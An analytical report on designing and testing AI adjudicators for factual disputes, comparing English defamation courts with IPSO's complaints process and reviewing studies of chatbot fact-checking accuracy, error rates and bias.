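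An average like this can mislead. Suppose the safeguard is a $1,000 interview with the main witness. Averaged over all cases, it is worth $800, so it fails the test. But it may help only in the quarter of cases that depend on a witness's word, where it cuts wrong findings by 16 percentage points. The interview is worth $3,200 in those cases and nothing in the rest, so the operator should pay for it only in that quarter. Powell preferred to set procedure by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", which makes sense for an agency that would find it expensive to sort its files. A language model can sort files cheaply, though it will sometimes misclassify a case.

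The sum also leaves out a lot:

- Losses differ between people, and later payment doesn't always repair them. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that his family, after losing their furniture too, had to sleep in one bed.
- People outside the case can lose. If the paper withdraws a true story, residents' families don't learn about the lift. If the owner works out who the employee is, the employee may lose his job.
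- A safeguard can reduce mistakes against one side and increase them against the other. An overall error rate hides this.
- If Waldron is right that a hearing shows respect, it has some value even when it changes no results.

Most operators don't know their error rate, and appeals are a poor guide to it. In *Mathews*, the parties offered reversal rates between 3.3% and 58.6%, depending on whether they calculated reversals as a share of all decisions or only of a group of appealed decisions. Powell treated these figures as relevant but far from decisive.

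The constitutional right in *Mathews* restricts only government, so a private tribunal can ignore the test without violating the Constitution. It may be tempted to count its own costs and ignore other people's losses. The test's three factors are still a sensible guide for designing a private tribunal.

### The two procedures side by side

The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) handles complaints about most British newspapers and magazines, though not the Guardian, the Independent or the Financial Times. Its member publishers fund it. IPSO's *Regulations* (2024), *Our complaints process* and *Complaints FAQs* set out the procedure, which the table compares with a defamation claim in England.

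| Stage | English court | IPSO | Can an AI adjudicator copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | A person whose reputation the words seriously harm, within one year | Anyone, about a significant inaccuracy on a general point of fact; mostly those affected on other matters. Four months, or up to 12 if the article is still online | Yes |
| Cost | Court fees and usually lawyers; the loser normally pays most of the winner's costs | Free | Yes, if someone else pays |
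| Notice | Letter of claim, then a formal claim | IPSO sends the complaint to the publisher | Yes |
| Time to answer | 14 days for the letter; normally up to 28 for a defence | Up to 28 days to settle directly, then usually 7 days to answer questions | Yes |
| Meaning of the words | Judge chooses one meaning, often early on | Committee interprets the article in its ruling | Yes |
| Disclosure | Each side hands over relevant documents, even damaging ones | Both sides see whatever the Committee relies on | Sharing, yes; forcing disclosure needs legal powers |
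| Witnesses | Oral evidence and cross-examination | Written material only | Questions, yes; punishing lies needs a court |
| Confidential sources | Paper keeps the name secret unless disclosure is necessary on a listed ground | IPSO cannot demand the name | Yes, but a confidential interview needs a trusted person |
| Burden and standard of proof | Publisher proves truth on the balance of probabilities | Committee decides whether the code was breached; no stated standard | Yes, and it should state both |
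| Reasons | Judgment | Ruling, but no letter for some early rejections | The format, yes |
| Remedy | Damages, injunction, published summary of the judgment | Correction or published criticism; no compensation | Only with a contract or law behind it |
| Appeal | Higher court, usually with permission | Review of the process only | Needs a person |
| Publication | Hearing and judgment normally public | Ruling published, normally with names | Yes |

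### The care-home dispute in court

The owner must first show that the story has seriously harmed his reputation or is likely to. Before anyone argues about the engineer, the judge may decide what the story meant to an ordinary reasonable reader. It might have meant that the owner knew the lift was dangerous and let residents use it, or only that there were grounds to investigate him. Both sides then know which meaning the paper has to defend. An AI adjudicator could do the same by sending the parties its reading of the claim before they submit evidence.

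Under the Defamation Act 2013, truth is a defence, and the publisher has to prove it. The paper has to prove that there was a second warning. Proving that the employee told the reporter about one isn't enough, because English law treats someone who repeats an allegation much like someone who makes it.

Disclosure might settle this without the employee. The owner must search for relevant documents and hand over those that hurt his case, including any emails in which his manager mentions the engineer. The court can also order the lift company to produce the job sheet. An AI adjudicator has no such power over anyone who hasn't agreed to it, and a missing document may affect its ruling more than the quality of the model does.

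The manager and the engineer can give evidence in court, and the other side's lawyer can question them. Cross-examination doesn't reliably expose liars. As a trial judge in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), Leggatt wrote that judges in commercial cases should rely little on what witnesses remember and base their findings on documents and known facts. He still thought cross-examination was useful for testing the documents and exposing a witness's motives and working habits. A model could ask many of the same questions, but a witness wouldn't risk prison for lying to it.

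If the employee stays anonymous, the reporter can testify about what he told her. This is hearsay, meaning evidence of what somebody said outside court. English civil courts accept hearsay but may give it little weight, and they consider whether the party relying on it could reasonably have called the original speaker as a witness.

If the judge finds the second warning unproved, the paper may still win. The inspector's letter proves the first warning, and the defence of truth still holds if the unproved part does no serious further harm to the owner's reputation. The paper could also show that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, a defence that can succeed even when the statement was false. An owner can therefore lose a defamation case without the court finding that the story was true. An AI verdict on the second warning would settle a narrower question than the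 court does, so it would not be a sound prediction of who would win in court.

The result also depends on the country. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a private person who sues a newspaper over a matter of public concern must prove the statement false. Public figures must also show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. If the only evidence were one anonymous account and one flat denial, the newspaper would probably fail to prove the statement true in London, and the owner would probably fail to prove it false in New York. An operator with users in both places has to choose who bears the burden of proof.

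If the paper ignores the claim, the owner can get a default judgment, and the court need not investigate whether the story was true. The judge can set the judgment aside if the paper presents a defence with a real prospect of success. IPSO instead gives the publisher a reasonable deadline, after which its Complaints Committee may decide the case on the material it has. If the complainant stops responding, IPSO may close the complaint.

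### Confidential sources

The right to be heard conflicts with source protection. The owner can't properly answer the employee's account without knowing who gave it, but the employee may have spoken only because the reporter promised not to name him.

The leading European case began in November 1989, when someone telephoned William Goodwin, a trainee journalist at *The Engineer*, and said that a company called Tetra was raising a £5 million loan and had financial problems. The information came from a confidential plan, a copy of which had disappeared from a room that Tetra's accountants had left unattended for an hour. Tetra obtained an order forbidding publication, then asked the court for Goodwin's notes to find the source and sue.

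Section 10 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981 protects sources unless disclosure is necessary for justice, national security, or the prevention of disorder or crime. The English courts thought disclosure was necessary for justice. In the House of Lords, Lord Bridge weighed the threat to Tetra's business and its employees' jobs against the importance of protecting the source. He gave that protection less weight because the source had taken part in a serious breach of confidence. Goodwin still refused to hand over the notes, and the High Court fined him £5,000.

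Goodwin then took the case to the European Court of Human Rights and won, as EachOther's *Protect The Source* recounts. In *Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the court held that an order to reveal a source violates freedom of expression unless there is "an overriding requirement in the public interest". It reasoned that if courts expose sources, other people with something important to report may stay silent. It also took into account that Tetra already had an order against publication.

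Protection for journalists' sources is less consistent in the United States. According to Senator Wyden's office, 48 states and the District of Columbia have some form of shield law or reporter's privilege, which lets journalists refuse to identify sources, but there is no federal shield law. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *States must step up to protect journalist-source confidentiality* adds that the state laws don't always stop demands for names. Catherine Herridge, a former Fox News reporter, faces a penalty of $800 a day until she reveals her sources, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Private Matters*. A scientist had subpoenaed her to identify them, according to Stern (2026) in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources*. In November 2026 Herridge was asking the Supreme Court to hear the case, Johnson (2026) reported in *Veteran reporter asks SCOTUS to hear case on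 protecting confidential sources*.

A right to withhold a source's name doesn't make the source's account stronger evidence. In *Downing v. Monitor Publishing* (1980), a libel case, New Hampshire's Supreme Court went further and held that if a paper refused to name its source, the court could presume that no source existed. That seems too harsh as a general rule, since reporters have good reasons to keep promises of confidentiality. But it is unfair to the other side to give full weight to an account they can't test.

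Under its regulations, IPSO can't demand material that would reveal a confidential source, and its Committee can use only information that both sides have seen. The paper could therefore submit the reporter's notes with identifying details removed. The owner would see the same notes and could argue that they prove very little.

An AI adjudicator could adopt both rules unchanged. A trusted person might also interview the employee and report whether he was in a position to know about the warning, but the operator should avoid learning his name. Section 10 covers a person's sources for a publication "for which he is responsible". The operator isn't responsible for the newspaper's article, so it may have a weaker claim to protection than the reporter. The owner's lawyers could also ask for any name in the operator's system logs.

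### The care-home dispute at IPSO

The owner fills in a form, which is free and doesn't require a lawyer. IPSO's staff check that the complaint falls within IPSO's remit and suggests a possible breach of the Editors' Code, the rules IPSO enforces. They then normally refer him to the paper for up to 28 days to try to settle the complaint. The editor may offer something IPSO can't order, such as an apology or a follow-up story. If the owner rejects an offer that IPSO considers satisfactory, IPSO can close the complaint once the paper has done what it promised.

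If the two sides can't agree, a complaints officer puts questions to both and passes the answers to the Complaints Committee. Its 12 members are the chair, six independent members and five people with experience in the industry. None may be a serving editor.

Clause 1 of the code requires publishers to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information, to correct significant inaccuracies, and to distinguish comment and conjecture from fact. The Committee might well decide that the paper should have presented the second warning as one employee's claim and asked the owner about it. It could then uphold the complaint without deciding whether the engineer had ever spoken to the manager. This is often a wise way to handle thin evidence. An operator could give its model the same option, as long as the published ruling makes clear that the paper's mistake was overconfidence and that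 the warning may have happened.

The Committee gives detailed reasons. The television personality Ferne McCann complained that the Sun on Sunday had used her name and photograph in a story about her former partner, who was in prison for an acid attack. The ruling in IPSO's minutes summarises each side's case, quotes the relevant clauses and answers her points in turn. The Committee accepted that the headline was ambiguous by itself, but found that the first line of the article clarified it, and did not uphold her complaint. She complained on 10 July 2025, and IPSO concluded the case 167 days later, on 24 December.

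If the care-home owner wins, the Committee can require the paper to publish a correction or an adjudication, which is a criticism of the paper. The Committee decides the wording and position. It can't award him compensation or force the paper to apologise. IPSO runs a separate arbitration scheme for legal claims, with awards of up to £60,000.

Either side can request a review within 14 days, but only on the ground that the process was substantially flawed. If the independent reviewer agrees, the case goes back to the same Committee. IPSO offers no appeal to a party who thinks the Committee simply misjudged the evidence.

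### IPSO's record and its critics

In 2025 IPSO received 6,534 complaints and investigated 555 of them, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025*. The Committee upheld 53 and rejected 62. The parties settled another 193, and complainants dropped 56. For the other 191, IPSO had chosen someone else's complaint about the same matter as the lead one. Complaints that raised a possible breach took 81 days on average, and the rest took 12.

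These figures can make IPSO look almost useless or rather successful:

| Measure for 2025 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld, out of all complaints received | 53 / 6,534 | 0.8% |
| Upheld, out of those investigated | 53 / 555 | 9.5% |
| Upheld, out of those the Committee ruled on | 53 / 115 | 46% |
| Upheld or settled, out of those investigated, without the 191 | 246 / 364 | 68% |

IPSO's annual report says that 68% of investigations had a favourable outcome for complainants, which matches the last row. IPSO's critics prefer the first row. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) points out that upheld and settled cases together make up less than 4% of all complaints. The Panel, which checks press regulators against the criteria in a Royal Charter, also notes that IPSO's count of investigations for 2025 includes the 191,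 a category it had left out in earlier years. Without them the count was 364, up from 307 in 2024 but the same as in 2023.

A low success rate doesn't by itself prove that IPSO is rejecting good complaints, because many complaints may be hopeless. Some are about taste, or about papers that IPSO doesn't cover. An outsider would have to read the rejected complaints to find out, and that is difficult. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026) reports that IPSO dismissed 3,785 complaints at the first stage in 2025 without publishing its reasons. Sparkes and Chivers write for Hacked Off, which campaigns for stricter press regulation, and say the group has seen strong complaints among those dismissed. The Press Recognition Panel objects that a recent rule change lets IPSO reject more complaints without writing to explain.

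Someone who hears nothing from IPSO for 21 days should assume that it has closed the complaint, and has 35 days from IPSO's last contact to ask for a review. After a written rejection, the limit is seven days. IPSO always replies to people who complain about an article that concerns them, so the care-home owner would at least know the status of his complaint.

The Panel also criticises IPSO for never having fined a publisher or launched a standards investigation, its procedure for serious or systemic breaches. It thinks individual complainants have to do too much of the work. Ramsay and Barnett (2021) argue in *IPSO* that publishers set the body up to avoid scrutiny, and question whether it is a regulator at all.

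IPSO replies that an adjudication is a strong deterrent because editors dislike having to publish their mistakes where staff, readers and rivals can see them. It also cites an external review by Sir Bill Jeffrey, which IPSO says found that it operated independently and had a good influence on the industry. The review is a better answer to the charge that publishers control IPSO's decisions than to the complaint about missing reasons.

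Free access also exposes IPSO to mass complaints, a problem it is only starting to face. In 2026 it received 25,000 complaints, nearly four times the total for 2025, over articles about Misan Harriman, who heads London's Southbank Centre. Press Gazette's *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints* indicates that AI may have written them. IPSO can combine complaints about the same point, and an AI adjudicator that charges nothing will need a similar rule.

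Impress, a smaller British press regulator, meets the 29 Charter criteria, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025). IPSO does not meet them. The criteria include standards for independence, funding and complaints handling. They also require a power to direct apologies as well as corrections, so Impress could order the apology that the care-home owner can't get from IPSO. But most large publishers have stayed out of the recognised system, and a regulator can't give orders to a paper that hasn't joined.

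The German Press Council has narrower powers. It can't impose fines or award compensation, and its strongest sanction is a public reprimand, which the publication is supposed to print. Anyone can complain free of charge, including people whom the article doesn't affect. Its complaints committees consist of publishers' and journalists' representatives, whereas independent members have a majority at IPSO. Editors may take criticism more seriously when it comes from people who have done the job, but a care-home owner who complained about an article could reasonably wonder whether such a committee would judge its own profession impartially.

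### What an AI adjudicator can copy

Much of this procedure doesn't depend on who decides. An AI adjudicator can send notice, check that it arrived, allow a fair time to answer and show each side the other's evidence. It can also give every rejected complainant an explanation, which IPSO doesn't do. The explanation would take almost no effort to produce, though someone would still have to test whether it reflected the real grounds for the decision.

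The agency handling Eldridge's case sent him a provisional decision with reasons, so he knew which points to answer. This is another useful model for an AI adjudicator, but the experiments with scripted pushback suggest that the party should have to identify an error or supply new evidence, and that the other side should see the response.

Other safeguards depend on legal powers, whoever decides the dispute. Courts can compel documents and punish lies because the law allows it. A private human tribunal would need the same legal backing, so replacing the model with a retired judge wouldn't force anyone to hand over the engineer's job sheet.

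The reviewer needs to be a person, but neither courts nor press councils offer a good review procedure to copy. IPSO reviews only the process, and arbitration law lets courts set awards aside only on narrow grounds. English appeal courts can correct mistakes of fact but hesitate to do so, partly because only the trial judge saw the witnesses. That reason doesn't apply when a model has decided on documents alone. The reviewer is in as good a position to judge the same documents, so she should be free to decide the facts afresh.

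## Checking whether the verdicts are accurate

If a company says its AI adjudicator is 90% accurate, it must have compared the verdicts with something, and a buyer should find out what. Because a live dispute has no answer key, testers use substitutes: cases whose answers they already know, the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, how often those fact-checkers agree with one another, and later corrections.

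### What to compare the verdicts with

Tests on questions with known answers give the clearest measure of accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from BBC News reports published the same day in six languages, so the chatbots had to search the web. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Scores were lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

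These scores mostly measure how well a system finds sources. A typical question was which city would host a round of peace talks, which nobody disputed, and over 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right source. For the care-home dispute, there is no article to find. A tester could instead invent a similar dispute, write all the documents and decide in advance whether the engineer gave the warning. This would test how the system weighs evidence, although invented evidence is usually tidier than real evidence.

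A narrower test gives a model a document and checks whether the model's account of it includes anything that isn't there. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated in this way at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. An adjudicator with this fault could attribute a statement to the inspector's letter that the inspector never wrote.

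Comparing a system's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers tests it on claims that people really dispute. But this measures agreement with the fact-checkers, including their mistakes, and a system that can search the web may simply find the published verdict. DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims checked by the American organisation PolitiFact. The models had to choose among six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the models scored only 0.1 to 0.3 from memory, on a scale where 1 is perfect and every label counts equally. Web search helped somewhat. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best set-up's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

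The researchers conclude that access to good information matters more than reasoning. They may be right, but the summaries came from the same articles that supplied the answers. The 0.90 score shows that a model can read a fact-check and apply its label, but a newspaper in a new dispute has no fact-check to give the model.

Court verdicts can also be wrong, so they are an imperfect standard for checking an AI's verdicts. In October 2025, law students in North Carolina staged a mock trial based on a real robbery case, with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. All three voted to acquit, whereas the real judge had convicted and an appeal court had upheld the conviction, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). The disagreement doesn't show which verdict was wrong, and the AI jury heard students acting as witnesses, so it didn't have the same evidence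 as the judge.

Later correction comes closest to what the parties care about, because it can expose a mistake in an actual ruling. If the engineer's diary turns up and shows he was abroad, the operator learns that its finding was wrong. But most mistakes are never discovered this way. A low correction rate may mean that the rulings are accurate, or that losing parties can't afford to keep looking for evidence. Corrections also take time, and the operator may have changed the model before they arrive.

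### Grok and Perplexity against human fact-checkers

The largest study of AI fact-checking in everyday use is *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026). It covers 1,671,841 English-language requests that users on X made to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search assistant, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events.

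In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's agreed 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another significantly more often, 64.0% of the time.

It's tempting to read 54.5% as Grok's accuracy, but the human figure shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that every claim is either true or false, and that two fact-checkers each get 76% of claims right and make unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

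$$0.76^2 + 0.24^2 \approx 0.64$$

A flawless system would agree with either fact-checker only 76% of the time. A system that agreed with them 54.5% of the time would be right on about 59% of claims. The real ratings were more complicated than this calculation assumes, and fact-checkers who read the same sources probably share some mistakes. Still, agreement among humans indicates how hard the claims are, and a system could be more accurate than the humans without agreeing with them much more often than they agree with each other.

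Grok and Perplexity also disagreed with each other. They agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. They disagreed more mildly on the remaining third or so.

Grok did better through the developer interface, which lets programmers send requests to a model directly. Its agreement with fact-checkers there did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Buyers should therefore test the finished product, because the underlying model's good results may not carry over to it.

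The gap looks smaller in a later version of the study. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites that version's results for 188 posts, on which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (57.9% versus 59.3% of the time). A percentage from 100 posts can easily be off by ten points, so the larger sample deserves more weight. The fact-checkers disagreed with one another in about four comparisons out of ten, so many of these posts may have had no clear answer.

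Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, but this did not happen with Perplexity. The name on a verdict can therefore affect who believes it, regardless of its accuracy. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, while Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to ask Perplexity.

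### Language models compared with judges

Legal experiments offer another kind of known answer, because researchers can write a case in which the law favours one outcome. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal concerned a military commander who had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

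The experiment varied whether an earlier decision by the same tribunal favoured upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the commander came across as sympathetic (he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation) or unsympathetic (he ridiculed the tribunal). Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times.

GPT-4o and the students tended to follow the earlier decision and weren't swayed by sympathy. The judges were swayed by sympathy and gave the earlier decision little weight. The groups differed most when the commander was sympathetic and the earlier decision favoured conviction. In those cases, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with about 91% of the students and only 40% of the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to get the model to decide more like the judges, including an instruction to take sympathy into account, with little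 success. In most reruns on other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, the results were again closer to the students'.

Posner and Saran think GPT-4o judged like a student, competently but applying rules mechanically where an experienced judge might see a reason to depart from them. They reject the idea that it was the better judge, because that would imply that students are better judges than professionals. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be better at ignoring sympathy in a one-hour exercise and still be worse at running a trial. They also concede that there is no objective standard for saying whose decisions were better.

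Their later study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used GPT-5 and a more ordinary case. A passenger hurt in a car crash is owed $750,000 for pain and similar losses under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps the amount at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies. Wyoming courts follow a clear rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both people lived.

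GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92%, GPT-4o at 90%, o4-mini at 79%, Llama 4 Maverick at 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 at 50%. The weak scores came from older or less capable models, so they are poor evidence about a system sold today.

The judges' 52% score may understate their accuracy. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer, and suggest that some judges wanted a badly injured woman to receive full compensation. Judges gave the expected answer in 10 of 13 Wyoming cases but only 22 of 48 South Dakota cases. If the South Dakota cases had more than one defensible answer, the fairest comparison includes only the 13 judges who decided Wyoming cases.

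The earlier GPT-4o runs show how agreement with humans can be a misleading measure of accuracy. In one set of South Dakota cases, 12 of the model's 21 wrong decisions relied on where the two people lived after the accident, but the legal test is where they lived at the time of the accident. Nine of the judges' 17 wrong decisions made the same mistake. A test that used the judges' decisions as the answer key would have given the model credit for making the same mistake.

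For someone choosing an AI to rule on facts, though, the main limitation of both experiments is that the facts were already settled. The war-crimes materials included a statement of agreed facts, and an earlier judge had written the findings in the car-crash case. GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that it can apply a stated rule to stated facts, but very little evidence that it could work out whether the engineer spoke to the manager.

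### Why the mix of cases matters

A losing party can't tell from an accuracy figure alone, even a correct one, how likely the ruling is to be right. That also depends on what share of the challenged statements are false. Suppose a system rules on 1,000 statements and is right about 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones.

| Share of challenged statements that are false | False statements it calls false | True statements it calls false | Share of its "false" findings that are right |
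|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 99% |

In the first row, 900 of the statements are true, and the system wrongly condemns a tenth of them. Those 90 mistakes equal the number of false statements it catches, so a reporter it rules against has an even chance of having been right. The general formula is

$$\text{share of "false" findings that are right} = \frac{cp}{cp + w(1-p)}$$

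where $p$ is the share of challenged statements that are false, $c$ is the share of false statements the system catches, and $w$ is the share of true statements it wrongly condemns. The problem reverses for "true" findings. When 90% of the challenged statements are false, only half of the statements that the system clears are really true.

The share of true claims varies this much across real collections. Wack and Warren calculate that professional fact-checkers rated only 8% of the claims they checked as true, because they mostly choose claims that look false. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, rated 73.7% true. In a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true, excluding those on which it gave no clear verdict. That figure depends on Grok's own verdicts, but it would be close to the actual share if Grok were equally accurate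 on true and false posts. At 80% accuracy on both, for example, about 52% of the posts would be true.

A system can look good on claims that fact-checkers have rated and do badly elsewhere. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), for example, used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, to score PolitiFact claims, of which 1,958 were false or mostly false and 201 were true or mostly true. With the main cutoff, the model correctly classified 92.3% of the false claims but only 52.2% of the true ones. Its overall accuracy was about 89%, lower than the 91% a system would have scored by calling every claim false.

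About 95% of the model's "false" verdicts were right on PolitiFact's mix of true and false claims. With the same error rates, that share would fall to 66% if half the claims were false and to 18% if a tenth were. Whoever selects the cases can therefore change how reliable a "false" verdict is without changing the model.

### The value and cost of "insufficient evidence"

A system that must answer true or false will guess when the evidence doesn't settle the question. A third verdict lets it decline to rule instead. Suppose a system decides 100 cases and gets 80 right, but gets only 10 of the hardest 20 right, no better than a coin toss. If it declines those 20, it gets 70 of the remaining 80 right, and its accuracy on the cases it decides rises from 80% to 87.5%.

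The parties in the other 20 cases get no ruling, although the system would have decided ten of those cases correctly. An operator can also raise its advertised accuracy by declining difficult cases, so it should publish the share of cases it declines alongside its error rates.

How "not enough evidence" is defined can decide who wins. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) uses this verdict when the material indicates that relevant evidence can't be found. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) counts a claim as refuted if a thorough search finds nothing to support it. That rule may suit a scientific claim that researchers would have studied if it were plausible. In the care-home case, where a conversation beside a lift may have left no written trace, the rule would put the burden of proof on the newspaper, and no one would be told.

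Operators also need a rule for claims that the evidence only partly supports. Pavlíček and colleagues instructed their models to answer "supported" only when the evidence established the whole claim. If the newspaper wrote that the owner had received two warnings but could document only one, the verdict would be "not enough information". An operator that splits the claim can at least tell readers that the documented warning was given.

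In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026), the model decides when the evidence is too weak for a verdict, with no separate formula. This is simple to build, but the operator can only find out the standard of proof by testing. The system also labels the kind of source behind each verdict, and one label is for the model's own memory. An adjudicator could use that label to withhold any ruling that rests on evidence the parties haven't seen.

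Readers may also misunderstand the verdict. In an experiment with an early version of ChatGPT, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that people believed false headlines more after the chatbot said it was unsure about them. Hedged verdicts can also cast doubt on accurate statements. Wack and Warren had Perplexity recheck a sample of posts on which Grok had given a mixed answer. Perplexity could resolve 167 of them, and it judged 100 of those accurate. A published ruling of "insufficient evidence" should therefore identify the missing evidence and the side that had to supply it.

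### How to test a system

A buyer can run the following test before signing a contract, and a critic can run most of it on any system that is open to the public.

1. **Build a blind test set.** Collect true and false statements from the kind of dispute the system will handle, with the documents each side would submit, and keep the answers from the operator. Have two people label each statement independently, and set aside those on which they disagree. Prefer events that happened after the model's training, but check that nobody has published the answer, since *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* questions whether recent test claims are really new to the models. Add cases from which the decisive document is missing, where the right verdict is "insufficient evidence". Use the languages the parties will use: the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested averaged 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other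 languages.

2. **Run every case several times.** Five runs with the evidence in a different order each time, as in the experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, will expose many unstable verdicts. Report the share of cases in which all five agree. Conflicting answers were a visible problem with Grok in June 2025, when it gave inconsistent verifications of material from the Israel-Iran war, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Don't count repeated runs as extra cases, however. GPT-5's 200 correct answers came from eight versions of one lawsuit, and Posner and Saran compare such runs to asking the same person again.

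3. **Reword the question.** Put it neutrally, then as each party would put it. Include some questions that assume the disputed fact, such as "Who else was present when the engineer warned the manager?" Chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions in the study by Suzgun and colleagues fell to between 19% and 70% when the questions contained subtle false premises. The most vulnerable one accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Parties to a dispute have every reason to write questions like these.

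4. **Calculate two error rates.** The rate of wrongly condemning is the share of true statements that the system calls false. The rate of wrongly clearing is the share of false statements that it calls true. An average can hide a great deal: GPT-4.1's 50% in the car-crash experiment looks like guessing, but the model got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong.

5. **Apply the rates to the expected mix of cases.** If nobody knows the mix, try several.

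Suppose a test of this kind on 200 statements gives these invented results:

| | Called false | Called true | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true statements | 6 | 74 | 20 |
| 100 false statements | 70 | 5 | 25 |

The system wrongly judges 6% of true statements false and wrongly clears 5% of false ones. These error rates are low, but the reliability of its "false" findings also depends on how many of the statements are false. If half are false, about 94% of those findings will be right. If only a tenth are false, 1,000 statements will produce 95 correct "false" findings and 54 mistaken ones, so only about 64% will be right.

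Even that 56% is uncertain. With six mistakes in 100, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. At 2%, 80% of "false" findings would be right, but at 13%, only 37% would be. A buyer who expects most challenged statements to be true should therefore put several hundred true statements in the test set, even if that means including fewer false ones.

A critic who can see only the published rulings can draw a random sample of the "false" findings and have independent fact-checkers investigate them without seeing the verdicts. This estimates how often the system's "false" findings are correct, and the critic doesn't need to know what share of all the disputed statements were actually false. The critic would need a second sample, drawn from statements the system cleared, to find the mistakes that hurt the people who complained.

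## Checking whether the errors favour one side

Two AI adjudicators can have the same error rate but treat the parties very differently. Suppose each rules on 200 disputes between care-home owners and newspapers and gets 20 of them wrong. One system wrongly favours each side ten times. The other wrongly favours the owner 18 times and the newspaper twice. Both are 90% accurate, but a newspaper has good reason to refuse the second system.

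Bias is error that leans like this towards one kind of party or one kind of evidence. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) gives a formal definition, which in simplified form is

$$\text{bias}_g = \left|\,\text{average of } (Y - f) \text{ over the cases in group } g\,\right|$$

Here $f$ is the probability the system gives to one side being right, and $Y$ is 1 if that side is right and 0 if it isn't. If the system gives owners an average 70% chance in cases where they file more pages, but owners are right in only 55% of those cases, its bias in that group is 15 percentage points. The paper calculates this separately for low-confidence and high-confidence verdicts and takes the worst figure, so that opposite errors can't cancel out.

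*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) separates bias from two problems that people often confuse with it. A system is inconsistent if an irrelevant detail changes its output, whichever way the output moves. It is unequally accurate if its errors are larger for one group than for another. In the paper's hypothetical example, men and women both receive 150 months in prison, but a model predicts 100 months for the men and 200 for the women. The model is biased, but it is equally inaccurate for both groups, since each prediction is off by 50 months.

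### A strict rule or a biased judge?

Consumers will lose more often under a rule that makes them prove their claims than under one that makes companies disprove them. If the operator announces the rule and the system applies it evenly, those extra losses are not errors under the rule, although the rule may be unfair.

A tester can often distinguish the effect of the burden of proof from a bias in favour of companies. Whoever makes a claim has the burden of proving it, so the burden should count against a company that says a customer owes it money. A bias would help the company whether it was making the claim or defending against one. The burden also matters only when the evidence is thin, so it can't be the explanation if consumers still lose too often in well-documented cases.

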